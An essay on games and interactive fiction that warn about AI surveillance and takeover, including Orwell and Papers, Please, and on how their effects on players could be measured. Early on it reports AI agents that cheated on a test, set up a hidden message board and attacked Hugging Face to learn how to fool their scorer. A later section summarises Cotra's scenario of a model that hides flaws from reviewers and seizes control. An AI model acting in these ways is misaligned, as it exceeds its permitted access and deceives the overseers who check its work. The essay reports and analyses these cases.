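# Games that warn about AI: playing inside surveillance states and AI takeovers, and what players take away

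## What these games are and what it would mean for them to work

*The Common Eye* is a free browser game set on Boston Common. The player sits at a rooftop terminal and works for a fictional company that has 47 cameras trained on the park. The company supplies clues about a target, and the player checks them against the GPS pings, purchases and Bluetooth signals of the people below, then flags whoever seems to fit. The player earns commission for a right guess and loses money for a wrong one. The crowd grows from six people to 22 over ten levels. By the tenth, the player has discovered that one of the profiles, User #999, is their own.

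The developer, who publishes as Bebo_PR, built the game for a course at Northeastern University. It belongs to a small genre of games and interactive stories that place the player in a society where AI watches or governs people, or in an AI takeover. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive power and humans can no longer correct or stop them. The makers want the public to understand a danger, and usually to feel it too. Many of the works are interactive fiction, mostly text stories whose course depends on the reader's choices. A few works in the genre, such as *Orwell* (2016), are commercial releases, and many of the recent ones are free and run in a browser.

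Such games can be clever without succeeding. Finding out what a game changed takes an experiment, not just makers' accounts of what they hope for and players' accounts of what they felt. Researchers have run controlled tests of games about privacy, poverty and misinformation, but they seem to have run none of games about AI surveillance.

### Three dangers that games tend to merge

The danger in *The Common Eye* is that people use AI to surveil and control other people. The harm comes from the technology doing what its operators want. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a "power-hungry, ruthless few" gain control of the future through robot armies and personalized propaganda. He cites a 2018 New York Times report on cameras and AI in China as evidence of early signs.

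Automated decisions that nobody can contest are dangerous even where no one is ruthless. For example, an employer might buy software to sort job applications. If the software marks down one group of applicants for reasons the employer cannot see, rejected applicants have nobody to ask why. In one route of Nell Watson's *AI Guardians*, a free educational game still in beta, the player works in human resources, screens résumés with an AI, and has to learn to spot its hidden biases.

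Then there is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the people who run it. In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. A design oversight had made some of the exercises impossible, and agents stuck on these began to look for ways to cheat. In the process they found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one agent turned the store into a message board.

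*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for the research non-profit METR, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised this as outside their task. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could fool it. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the others.

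The exact counts could be off. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they used AI, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that this model was among those that had taken part. The investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them. There is no doubt, however, that agents coordinated an attack nobody had ordered. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though this is a personal impression and there is no agreed scale for measuring it.

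A game can teach players about surveillance thoroughly without teaching them anything about loss of control. Every harm in *The Common Eye* starts with an employer who wants it done, and the remedies a player might think of afterwards (fewer cameras, stricter rules for companies that sell data) would have made no difference to the agents on the message board. A player learns from a surveillance game that monitoring is the problem, whereas OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by strengthening its monitoring. These lessons are compatible because monitoring people is very different from monitoring AI agents, but a player who has learned only a general dislike of monitoring has no way of knowing that.

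Many works blur the line between AI as someone's tool and AI that has escaped control. *A Week With Wanda* is a comic web game about a virtual assistant that sets out to improve the user's life. According to Futures Centre's *New online game imagines the dark side of AI's future*, Wanda ends up signing the user up for therapy and selling their location data. Wanda fits either description, and a player could leave worried about either. In the University of Calgary's *Entanglements* (2023), by Kathryn Blair and Zach McKendrick, the player's friends complain of police surveillance while a predictive social media app tries to help them in increasingly intrusive ways. *AI Guardians* separates the two risks. One route covers a biased résumé screener. In another, the player audits an AI agent that has learned to deceive and decides when to switch it off.

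The blurring may partly come from how people talk about the subject. The abstract of *Are You Being Played?* (2025), in the journal *Games and Culture*, lists privacy, surveillance and algorithmic control as the concerns that science fiction games reflect, but does not list an AI that turns on its operators.

### Where the player stands

Designers can put the player in four main positions. One is the watcher, who does the spying. In *Orwell*, the player joins a government surveillance programme to investigate a bombing, as SUPERJUMP's *Unseen Gazes in Orwell* recounts.

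The player can be one of the people under surveillance. *Nothing to Hide* reverses the usual stealth game by making Poppy Gardener, a politician's daughter, stay in view of a camera at all times. If she steps out of sight, three darts hit her at once. In the harder puzzles, the player picks up the cameras and carries them along. Kill Screen's *Nothing To Hide reminds us how accepting we are of total surveillance* reports that her father, who is running for office, begs her to post at least 400 smiling pictures of herself a day.

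In the builder role, the player makes the AI or decides its terms. *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) describes a board game in which players are American AI labs that compete for prestige and income while trying not to lose control of a rogue AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.) A builder can also have little power, as in *Dataville*, where the player is an underpaid data labeller who has to pay rent and whose choices shape how an AI behaves. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI or Nay-I?* is a borderline case, in which the player is a minister of technology who must decide whether to allow face identification and public surveillance.

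Finally, the player can be the AI. The best-known example is Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017), which is based on a thought experiment. Avin uses the game to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the argument that an extremely intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, including one that looks foolish to humans.

A player's role limits which dangers they are likely to meet. The roles of watcher and watched suit games about surveillance, because both belong to a system that works as intended. Loss of control is easier to show when the player is a builder whose AI unexpectedly disobeys, or is the AI itself. Designers can work against this tendency. *The Common Eye* turns its watcher into one of the watched, and in a second mode a former data broker shields people from an AI rival, though that rival is still harvesting data as intended.

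### How play might persuade

Ian Bogost's *Persuasive Games* (2007) sets out the best-known theory, which gives the name procedural rhetoric to arguments made through rules instead of words or pictures. Bogost reasoned that games are unusually good at representing how things work because a game, like much of the world, is a system of interlocking parts and behaviours. Games can therefore also argue for how things should work, by depicting it. In *Nothing to Hide*, a clear example, the darts come automatically whenever Poppy is out of view, so nobody has to tell the player that total surveillance makes privacy a crime.

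Bogost has since had doubts, which he set out in a chapter of de la Hera, Jansz and colleagues' *Persuasive Gaming in Context* (2021). Before the 2004 US election, he had predicted that by 2008 every candidate for major office would have a PlayStation-quality game to explain their policies. Candidates used YouTube and Facebook instead. Looking back at his own studio's work, he concluded that the existence of persuasive games had become their main effect. People liked the idea of a game about poverty or politics, but far fewer played one. In the same way, an article about a warning game may well raise concern about AI, but the game's rules would not be the cause.

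Bogost's other doubt is whether people who do play will draw the intended moral. *McDonald's Videogame* (2006), by the Italian designer Paolo Pedercini's project Molleindustria, gives the player charge of the pastures, feedlots, restaurant and head office of a fast-food company. Costs soon exceed revenue, and the player keeps the company going by clearing rainforest, mixing waste into the feed and corrupting officials. Bogost considers it a terrific example of procedural rhetoric, but several of his students came away feeling sorry for the chief executive for having such a hard job. They had understood the system but hadn't drawn the moral Pedercini intended. Similarly, a player of *Race to AGI* who has felt the pressure of rival labs may decide either that the labs are reckless or that they have no choice.

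Miguel Sicart had objected along these lines in *Against Procedurality* (2011). He argued that players make decisions and create their own experience, so a designer cannot fix a game's meaning in its rules. Pedercini seems to have guarded against this with his later game about the oil industry, *Oiligarchy*, which he followed with a written explanation of its premises. This led Bogost to ask why anyone should make the game if the text has to convey the message. The same question applies to the AI games. *The Common Eye* includes a developer's note on real data brokers, and *AI Guardians* has a glossary of more than 150 terms. If players of either game know more afterwards, they may have learned it from the reading. Bogost has not given up on the form, though he now calls it aspirational.

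A game can also persuade through its story. Psychologists call absorption in a narrative "transportation", and research links it to changes in belief. A text-heavy game with a strong plot might persuade this way even if its rules are trivial, in which case a short story might have worked as well.

Identification, the sense of sharing a character's position, is a related way for a game to persuade players. Bowey (2021), in a dissertation on protagonists, describes a trade-off in which definite beliefs make a character more interesting but stop players with conflicting values from identifying with that character. This is a problem for a game with a message, because the players worth persuading are probably the ones who won't identify with its protagonist. If the heroine hates surveillance, for example, those are the players who don't mind it.

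Complicity, the player's sense of having taken part in a wrong because the game required an action, is the route most particular to games. In *The Common Eye*, the player flags a stranger in a park for money, whereas a film viewer would only watch someone else do it. The developer says the design is meant to make players "complicit" before the surveillance turns on them, but players may not respond as intended. Some may feel guilty, and others may reason that flagging people was the only way to reach the next level and that any blame belongs to the designer.

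Avin values games more for exploration than for persuasion. Most ways of thinking about the future of AI, from novels to expert reports, leave the audience passive. A game lets people act within a possible future and try alternatives, and a simulator with many interacting parts can produce more combinations than an author could write out. His example is *Superintelligence*, a modification he helped make for the strategy game *Civilization V*. The player leads a nation that can win by building a superintelligence, at the risk of building an unsafe one that ends in catastrophe. The content of games also matters because they are popular. PRIO's *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of 19 military games and their audiences, found that games are a common way for people to first hear of AI's uses in war.

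Avin also acknowledges that fiction has weaknesses. It has to entertain, and what entertains need not be a good guide to the future. It favours extremes and tends to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm or a swarm of programs. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no bodies, only long file names in a cache. A surveillance camera is much easier to draw, which may be one reason so many of the games are about surveillance. Avin thinks interactive fiction shares most of these problems and is also limited by small budgets. He puts more hope in role-play among experts and other participants, an interest that led to the exercise *Intelligence Rising*.

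### What would count as working

These games can work in four ways. Players may learn something, for example that an AI agent can cheat on a test. They may feel more concern about a danger or more empathy with the people it harms. They may change an opinion, such as whether they support a law on facial recognition. Or they may act, for example by altering privacy settings, joining a campaign or writing to a representative. Telling a researcher that they intend to act does not count as acting. Each effect needs its own measurement, and one can change without the others. Bogost's students gained knowledge from the hamburger game, and they also came to empathize with the chief executive.

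To find out whether the game caused a change, a researcher needs some comparisons. Suppose 200 people rate, from 0 to 10, how concerned they are that AI systems might act against their operators. This is the pre-test. Chance then decides who plays what: 100 people play a warning game, and the other 100, the control group, play an unrelated puzzle. Everyone answers again straight afterwards (the post-test) and once more four weeks later (the delayed follow-up). The average scores, invented for illustration, might look like this:

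| Group | Pre-test | Post-test | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning game | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Unrelated puzzle | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The warning group gained 1.5 points, and the puzzle players gained 0.4 without being warned about anything, perhaps because the first questionnaire set them thinking. The game's own effect is the difference, 1.1 points. A researcher with only the top row and no follow-up would report 1.5. After four weeks, the warning group is 0.8 points above its starting point and the control group is still 0.4 above, which leaves an effect of 0.4 points, a little over a third of the original. Whether 1.1 points is large, and whether it could be due to chance, depends on how much individual answers vary and how many people took part.

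The wording of the question matters as much as the arithmetic. If the researcher had asked "How worried are you about AI?", a surveillance game might raise the score a lot, but the researcher couldn't tell whether players now feared the software or the people running the cameras. Asking about each danger separately would show which. The questions also shouldn't reveal the answer the researcher hopes for. Some designers try to avoid the same problem in the game itself by embedding the message instead of stating it.

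## Orwell, a game in which the player spies for the state

*Orwell: Keeping an Eye on You* is a mystery game that takes place entirely on a simulated computer desktop. Osmotic Studios, a team of three who met while studying game design in Hamburg, released it as a five-part serial in autumn 2016. The game is set in The Nation, a fictional country whose Safety Bill lets the government read citizens' private communications. The government does this with a secret computer system, also named Orwell, and recruits foreigners to operate it because it assumes they will be neutral. The player is one of these recruits.

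The story begins with a bomb in Freedom Plaza, a square in the capital. CCTV footage shows a blue-haired woman leaving just before the explosion, and facial analysis matches her to a police record. She is Cassandra Watergate, an artist. The police once arrested her for assaulting an officer at a protest in the same square, but a court acquitted her for lack of evidence. The player's supervisor, Symes, wants to know whether she planted the bomb.

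### From a chat message to an arrest

The screen shows sources on the right and a profile of each suspect on the left. The player starts with news articles and social media posts, moves on to chats and phone calls, and later gets into the suspects' computers. Melanie Taylor, the game's artist, described three levels of privacy to Couture (2017), in *Road to the IGF*: what people show to everyone, what they tell particular people, and what they meant nobody to see, such as their browser history. The game highlights certain phrases in the sources, called datachunks, and the player drags the ones that seem to matter into the profile.

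Symes sees only the profile, as Cross (2016) points out in *Believing is seeing*. He can't open the chat or web page that a datachunk came from, so he knows about the suspect only what the player has put in the profile.

A review by the writer Graeme Shimmin gives an example of how this can distort a harmless remark. Cassandra jokes that she is "torturing" a friend by making her go to a concert by a band the friend dislikes. If the player uploads the remark, Symes, who is looking for a bomber, receives it as an admission that Cassandra uses torture. She did use the word, but Symes can't see the context that shows she was joking.

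When datachunks contradict each other, the player may upload only one. Tregonning's example in *Breaking the Rules* is the alleged assault. Cassandra texts her friend Juliet that she attacked the officer in anger, and Juliet insists that Cassandra did it to protect her. Cassandra feels guilty and Juliet is trying to calm her down, so neither message is reliable, but the police will treat whichever one the player uploads as fact, and even as a confession. Shimmin was slightly annoyed that he could not withdraw an upload after realising it was wrong, though he took this to be deliberate.

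Both versions lead to Cassandra's arrest, which the player follows through her chat with a friend. Cross compared the text bubbles popping up to a countdown she couldn't stop. Then a second bomb goes off at a university, and the player learns that Cassandra was not the bomber.

From this point, the player's uploads can lead to deaths. The player finds two possible sites for a third bomb. The army defuses it if the player picks the right site and has gathered enough material for Symes to use in questioning Cassandra. Otherwise, many people die. The next suspect is Nina Maternova, a former army engineer with post-traumatic stress, who notices the intrusion into her computer and flees with her son. Depending on what the player uploads, she escapes, or the police arrest or kill her. If she escapes, she may shoot Symes.

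On the last day, the minister who commissioned Orwell takes over from Symes and allows only 20 more uploads. Juliet confesses to an activist group called Thought that she engineered the bombings. She says she did it to convince one person, the player, of how dangerous Orwell is. The activists ask the player to bring the system down. A player who incriminates them instead gets a promotion, and the government extends Orwell, to the public's delight. A player who incriminates the minister forces her to resign and ends the programme, but becomes a wanted criminal. Players can also upload their own file, which causes an outcry that ends Orwell too. According to TV Tropes, the last scene of every ending shows someone uploading information about the player.

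Tregonning points out that to reach the ending where the minister falls, the player goes through her private messages and sends lines from them to the police out of context. This is the abuse the player is supposed to be stopping. It also means that one unelected, barely trained employee decides a whole country's security policy. In Tregonning's view, the player inadvertently demonstrates Orwell's power while trying to destroy it.

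### What the makers wanted, and what players told them

Designer and writer Daniel Marx had the idea for *Orwell* in early 2014, a few months after Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In an interview before the release, Taylor spoke of an "urgent need to discuss" such topics (Carpenter, 2016, *Orwell will have you play as the surveillance state for once*).

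The team nevertheless refused to declare surveillance right or wrong. Taylor said in Kotaku's *You Can Make A Game About Government Surveillance* that people can feel bad when a game or film pushes them toward one opinion. She told NYU Game Center (2017) that this was also why players face no fine or lost score when they make someone look guilty, although the story changes. Still, Taylor said in the interview with Couture that the team wanted players to feel bad about certain decisions, and to have the creepy feeling of looking through a partner's phone and finding something private.

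The plot supports more than one conclusion. Reading people's messages can stop a bomb, and the person behind the bombs is an opponent of surveillance. A player could reasonably finish the game thinking that the state should have been reading Juliet's messages sooner. This openness makes for a better story, but it makes success hard to define, because almost any reaction would count if the aim is only to make players think about the subject.

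Marx told Kotaku that many people said the game "really creeped them out", and that some said they were now more aware of what they put online. Taylor believed that the contradictory datachunks had frustrated many players, but that many of them also saw the frustration as part of the point. These are anecdotes from people with an obvious stake in how the game is received. Players who approach a developer to talk about a game probably enjoyed it, and nobody knows how many others were unaffected. Nobody asked these players how careful they had been online before playing.

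Greater awareness also does not necessarily lead to action, as the makers knew from their own habits. Marx said he ought to change messaging apps but that everyone he knew used WhatsApp, and Taylor admitted that the team was "not super secure with our data". By 2017 they worried most that people had heard what Snowden revealed and did not care.

There seems to be no controlled study of *Orwell*'s players. The closest thing is a class blog, the College of Charleston's *Orwell & "Orwell"*, where 20 students wrote about the game after playing the second episode. They had also been discussing surveillance in class and reading the opening of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. By a rough count, half said they had become more alert to surveillance in their own lives. One had made their Instagram profile private, hidden their location on Snapchat and deleted some apps. Another said nothing had changed, because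 they weren't surprised by how much is online. Several found the game boring.

We can't tell from the blog what effect the game had on the students. They were answering a direct question about whether they were more alert to surveillance, and writing for a teacher who had just spent weeks on the topic. The student who changed the privacy settings gave the class discussions as the reason and mentioned the game afterwards. The game also crashed for some students, and the teacher offered a video of someone else playing as a substitute, so some of the 20 may not have played the whole episode.

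The posts are more useful as a record of how differently people respond to the same game. One student felt more strongly that nobody should have access to such information. Another thought it "very good" to have such surveillance in an investigation, but found it creepy that criminals might use it on innocent people. A third got so tired of hunting for highlighted text that they began uploading everything, which interfered with finding the third bomb. That student behaved much like a bored official, but attributed the behavior to the game's repetitive design.

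### Whom the state watches

The most serious criticism of *Orwell* concerns the people it leaves out. Cameron Kunzelman raised it after playing the demo, in Vice's *'Orwell' Is a Game About Surveillance That Misses The Details*, and again after finishing the game, in Waypoint, Vice's games site. He compared the game with the aftermath of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when Reddit users studied photographs of the crowd and wrongly accused two brown men who were watching the race, and commentators speculated about the bombers' ethnicity. In *Orwell*, which Kunzelman called "a surveillance mechanism without a subject", no newspaper blames the wrong ethnic group, and the data are always in order.

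The full game did not change Kunzelman's mind. Its suspects are mostly white professors, former executives and lawyers who happen to come into contact with the surveillance state. He contrasted them with the people he thought surveillance really falls on, such as Muslims on French beaches, where several cities had banned full-body swimsuits, and black women going through airport security. He also cited Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters*, which argues that surveillance has always focused on black people. He thought nobody could weigh safety against privacy without asking who gets watched most, and why.

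Marx replied that the team had left religion out completely and avoided making race a major point because the subject was "just too easy to get wrong or be misunderstood". Taylor added that a foreign, neutral investigator made it easier to deal with surveillance in general. Kunzelman found this explanation fair but disagreed with it. Cross had noticed the same gap in the first episode but was more forgiving because leaving out other politics gave the game a tight focus.

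Kunzelman is right that the game shows almost nothing about how people become suspects. Cassandra comes under suspicion because a camera correctly recognised her at the scene. The player never meets anyone the software has misidentified, or sees a neighbourhood with twice as many cameras as the next one, so a player who wanted to know whether surveillance is fair would need to look elsewhere. Players do learn how an official can misread people who are already under suspicion, which is a real part of the problem. Tregonning also thinks the game is superficial about the politics of surveillance, but praises how accurately it captures life on social media.

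### Papers, Please and the habit of obeying

Osmotic took much of its inspiration from Lucas Pope's *Papers, Please* (2013), in which the player is a border inspector in Arstotzka, a fictional communist country during the Cold War. The player checks travellers' documents and stamps an approval or refusal. Pay depends on how many people the player processes correctly, and mistakes bring citations and eventually fines. At the end of each day, the player has to cover the family's food and other bills with the money. New rules keep arriving, so each traveller takes longer to check.

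When a traveller is missing a document, the player can ask about it, and sometimes the traveller finds it in a pocket. But asking takes time, and the player earns the same for turning the person away at once. On the fifth day, a man with valid papers comes through and says his wife is next in line. She has no entry permit and says she will be killed if she goes back. The player can let her in and take the penalty, or refuse her and get paid.

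Tregonning reads both games as studies of obedience. He compares the inspector's routine to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and to Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and appealed to his duty. Most crime games reward a player for robbing a bank, but in *Papers, Please* a player who breaks the law of Arstotzka also breaks the rules of the game and is penalised. Morrissette, in *Glory to Arstotzka*, similarly places the inspector in an "iron cage of bureaucracy", and Kocik argues that the game exposes immigration systems that put paperwork before the lives and rights of migrants.

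The comparison with Milgram fits *Orwell* less well than *Papers, Please*. Taylor and her colleagues removed the penalties, so a player can protect Cassandra's friends without any family going hungry. Tregonning accepts that this makes the stakes simpler, and notes that players can resist directly only near the end. *Papers, Please* therefore makes players feel why an official might go along with a cruel rule, while *Orwell* is better at showing how the official's file comes to misrepresent a person.

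Experiments with *Papers, Please* suggest that many players do not notice their own coldness to refugees and learn from it in the way these readings assume. Peña, Hernández Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Game Perspective-Taking Effects on Players' Behavioral Intention, Attitudes, Subjective Norms, and Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned people to play either the immigration inspector or a newspaper editor in a game of similar style. After playing, the inspectors had less intention of helping immigrants than before, felt less able to help, and had a weaker sense that others expected it of them. The newspaper editors' scores did not change. A replication with Spanish participants, *Game perspective-taking effects on willingness to help immigrants*, again found that the inspectors' intention to help fell, and this time their attitudes toward helping also became less favorable.

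Neither result shows that players acted differently afterwards or became hostile to immigrants for good. But the effects were the opposite of what a critic of border regimes would hope for. Players may simply take on the outlook of whoever they play. *A Path Out* reports an experiment that fits this idea. People who spent 30 minutes playing a Syrian refugee escaping the war showed less prejudice toward Syrian refugees, and more empathy, than people who played an unrelated game with similar mechanics. A test of implicit attitudes found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

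One player's account, Mechanics of Magic's *Playing Papers, Please* (2026), shows that the same person can have both reactions. The writer concluded that the game trains players to suppress empathy and put efficiency first. Some stories still affected the writer, including one about a girl who said a man had mistreated her and her sister. The writer still felt some guilt and wondered what would happen to it over a full game.

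Like the border inspector, the player of *Orwell* works for the state, so the game might make players more comfortable with surveillance. It might also make them less comfortable, because they spend five or six hours reading about the lives of a few people instead of a few seconds on each passport. Only an experiment could show which effect it has. The findings make Marx's caution about race look more reasonable than it did in 2016. If playing a border inspector can make people less willing to help immigrants, then searching a Muslim suspect's messages in *Orwell* might leave some players more suspicious of Muslims, whatever the game's makers intended.

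### If a model did the reading

*Orwell* has little AI. Software matches a face and highlights phrases, and a person does the rest. Taylor told Kotaku that, after starting work on the game, she learned that the NSA does not use people, as the game does, to pick out data and enter it into a system. She said the agency collects everything, with even less context than the game's investigators have.

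A language model could now do the player's job, and the most obvious difference would be scale. The player investigates a handful of people, most of whom have some link to a bombing. A government with a capable model could have it read everybody's messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads the messages of 10 million people, of whom ten are planning an attack. It flags all ten, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The police now have about 10,010 suspects, all but ten of them innocent.

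The joke about torture, on the other hand, would probably cause less trouble, because current language models are usually good at recognising that someone who complains of torture by concert is joking, especially if they can read the whole chat. But a model that understands jokes would also be much more useful to a government that wanted a list of everyone who dislikes it. Players who learn from *Orwell* that surveillance is dangerous because it misses the context might therefore be wrongly reassured by AI that gets the context right.

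Replacing the player with a model would also remove the player's conscience. The last episode depends on the chance that the player will refuse. Whether a model would refuse depends on how its developers trained it, and a government could look for one that complies. The same applies to the sequel, *Orwell: Ignorance is Strength* (2018), a shorter game about fake news. The player investigates Raban Vhart, who runs an anti-government blog, and on the final day uses his private life to build stories that discredit him publicly. A model could both find the material and write the stories.

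If the model takes over the player's work, the human left in the system is Symes, who decides whom to arrest from a summary he cannot check. This may be the most useful thing a player of *Orwell* can learn about AI, since the player sees both the sources and the summary and knows how much they differ. The METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack also depended on a model's analysis, and they had to consider that the model might lie to them. In the game, Symes has to worry about a careless or disloyal employee, but never about the software, which has no aims of its own.

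## Short free games written to warn about AI

Francesca Gomez made *2050: Who's in Control?* with Arcweave, a tool for writing branching stories. The game is set in a society where the software may well have aims of its own. The player has just graduated from the British Institute for Human and AI Symbiotic Existence, which prepares people for life alongside superintelligent AI.

The graduate first decides how to make a living. One option is a basic income that covers accommodation, food and decent leisure activities in return for two hours a day of training AI models. The other is a service job. AI in this world hasn't yet mastered having a body, and employers still need people most in services. The basic income is a wage, although the game calls it universal, and people earn it by improving the systems that have left them with so little other work.

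The settings include a care home, a library, a beach and a villa owned by the Conti-Harris household. The characters include Aida, Fabio and the former founder of a company that built one of the leading models. An art gallery has short verses on Rosa Parks, Lorenzo de' Medici, Mark Zuckerberg and the fictional Conti Harris, whose "true intentions" are hard to define, according to the verse. The gallery seems designed to make players suspicious of generous rich men, with Parks as the example of someone who refused to comply.

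Gomez introduces the game with questions for players to answer. What is life like with a basic income, and without one? Can some people still be much richer than others when AI produces plenty for everyone? What happens when AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their makers intended? Only the last question is about loss of control, so a player could answer the title's question with "Conti Harris" or "the AI", and each answer implies a different remedy.

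Gomez seems not to have published player numbers or player feedback for *2050*. She says she drew on a June 2024 AI safety course run by the training organisation BlueDot and an essay by Ajeya Cotra.

### The argument behind the misaligned AI

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers what would happen if companies built extremely capable AI with roughly the methods they already had. She concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

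- Companies race to build the most powerful AI they can, and don't stop before it could defeat all of humanity.
- One training method is enough to get there. The company gives a large model a huge variety of tasks, people and automatic measures score the results, and training pushes the model toward whatever scores well.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety problems, such as prejudiced speech or an AI that deletes a whole codebase, but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

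Cotra makes the argument through a story about a company called Magma and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do scientific research, so it trains Alex to make creative, long-term plans. It also rewards Alex for behavior that looks safe to human reviewers. In the process, Alex learns a great deal about its situation, including that it is a model in training and what its reviewers are like.

The trouble comes from the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alex writes a program with a hidden fault. If it reports the fault, the reviewer gives it 6 points out of 10. If it keeps quiet, it gets 9 points when the reviewer misses the fault and none when the reviewer finds it. If the reviewer finds one fault in five, keeping quiet averages 7.2 points, which is more than Alex would get for reporting the fault. If the reviewer finds half of them, the average drops to 4.5, and reporting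 scores higher. But if Alex can predict which faults the reviewer will miss, it can hide only those and report the rest. It then looks honest and scores better than an honest model would. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

While Alex is in the lab, the damage is limited. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research in the outside world. Technology changes so fast that people lose track of what the copies are doing and can judge only whether things seem to be going well. At some point, Alex can get more reward by taking control of the reward itself, and stopping anyone from taking it back, than by pleasing people. Cotra thinks Alex would do much the same if it cared about something other than reward, because freedom and resources help with most goals. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance.

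Cotra calls the story in this exact form very unlikely and expects AI to develop more slowly, through many specialised models that keep learning after release. She assumes the race and the weak precautions to see what they would lead to, without predicting either. She also mentions researchers who thought such a fast scenario more likely than she did, but thought the risk of a power-seeking AI much smaller.

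Like Alex, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for a way to fool an automatic scorer. Seizing permanent control is a much bigger step, and Cotra's case for that step rests on reasoning about a system that nobody had built.

Fiction can make some of this argument well. A story can show what it is like to depend on systems that nobody around you understands. It can also give the player an AI that is helpful in every scene until it no longer needs to be, and the player may look back for warning signs and find none. The two-hour job in *2050* is especially promising because it puts the player close to the position of Magma's reviewers. A game could have players reward whichever answers they liked best, then show them the AI those rewards produced. The players would have helped cause the problem by doing an ordinary job in good faith.

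Cotra's argument is conditional, which is much harder to convey in a story than in an essay. A reader of the essay can reject one of the assumptions and see that the conclusion no longer follows. In a story set in 2050, everything has already happened, and a sceptical player can fairly object that the AI turns on people because the writer decided it would. Stories also have difficulty dramatising why obvious precautions might fail, since the reasons concern how a model changes over a long course of training.

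### Players who skip the text

Any argument in a text game also depends on players reading it, and some don't. The fullest accounts of players skipping text come from students, who had to write up their playtests on the site Mechanics of Magic as coursework.

Mechanics of Magic's *2072* describes a student's game that grew out of a disagreement with their father. He had warned that AI would take people's jobs, whereas the student thought it would remain a tool that people could use for good or bad. In the game, an 11-year-old girl looks for her missing grandmother and learns about the harm done by AetherTech, a monopoly. The student ran 11 playtests with at most nine different people, since the instructor and the teaching assistant each played twice.

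The second player skimmed the paragraphs and clicked as fast as she could. She took in some of it, exclaiming "There's no school?!" at a detail about the girl's life, but the student could not tell how much she had missed. Afterwards she said that the game interested her and that she liked the options, so a researcher who asked only whether she enjoyed it would have counted her as a success.

This player also felt more like an observer than a participant, so the student added branches and highlighted words that players could click to learn more. The grandmother's long stories showed what she thought of AI and the company, but players kept complaining about their length. The student first rewrote the stories so that each involved AI, then cut them from the plot. Another player had felt so little for the grandmother that she took the girl home whenever the game offered the choice, so the final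 version opens with the grandmother and the girl promising to meet in the park the next morning.

These changes probably made *2072* a better game, but its subject remained unclear. By the seventh test, the student no longer knew whether the goal was to question AI or monopolies. The teaching assistant later suggested adding more uses of AI, since the story took place in a world full of it. The student was pleased that the game produced the intended emotions, and the write-up records a gasp when someone points a gun at the girl, but not what any player concluded about AI or monopolies.

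Mechanics of Magic's *Malapert* has a clearer message and a different way of dealing with skimming. In the game, a company called Stelar rules the world and tracks everything people do. It is about to release Link, a device that reads thoughts. Cat, the daughter of a Stelar executive, goes to her mother's office building to destroy Link and eventually learns that her mother wanted to destroy it too.

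When this student displayed large chunks of text, players often clicked on an option before they had taken in what was happening, so the student made the text appear gradually. One classmate found the delay frustrating half the time but read every line, and felt trapped in a system that enforced good behaviour, much like Cat, who can't let her heart beat too fast because Stelar would notice. Some players asked to set their own pace, and another commenter reached the end and thought the page had stopped loading.

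The student expected players to value privacy more after playing. Of the three testers in the write-up, Clarissa came closest. She said beforehand that she didn't think about data or privacy. Afterwards she could see why it was important to stop one company from collecting everything, though she still half thought that only people planning something bad need to worry. Alyssa understood why society needs privacy, but the game didn't persuade her to do anything about her own. It also made her grateful to live somewhere that at least tries to respect privacy.

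Alyssa's gratitude points to a risk for every game of this kind. The makers exaggerate a danger so that players will notice it, but this can make the present look good by comparison. A company that tracks shopping habits may seem harmless next to one that reads thoughts. The student wondered what scenario could lead somebody to act, and wanted to find ways to show how data collection affects individuals. That is sensible, although two people's remarks to the game's maker are weak evidence either way.

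### Making the rules, story and images work together

The delayed text in *Malapert* slows the player down, gives the game its look and puts the player under the same restraint as Cat. *More than Interactivity* (2025), by a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Queen Mary University of London, argues that designers should aim for this kind of connection, in which decisions about rules, story and images depend on one another and none makes full sense alone. According to the paper, game design textbooks treat the rules as the heart of a game, and story and pictures as context or decoration. Ian Bogost's theory of procedural rhetoric likewise puts a game's argument in its rules.

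Its example is its own unfinished game, *Sea of Paint*. In the game, the dead leave traces in a man-made Sea, which stands for big data, and machines can use the Sea to bring back the spirits of the dead. The player operates one of these machines for a grieving client. The spirit is a woman who hoped to be a writer but became a data worker, one of the people whose labour goes into building AI. The player talks to her, finds keywords in what she says, and types them into an image generator to recover pictures of her life. Without the right keywords, the machine blends two pictures into one. The player needs three clear pictures out of five to reach the ending.

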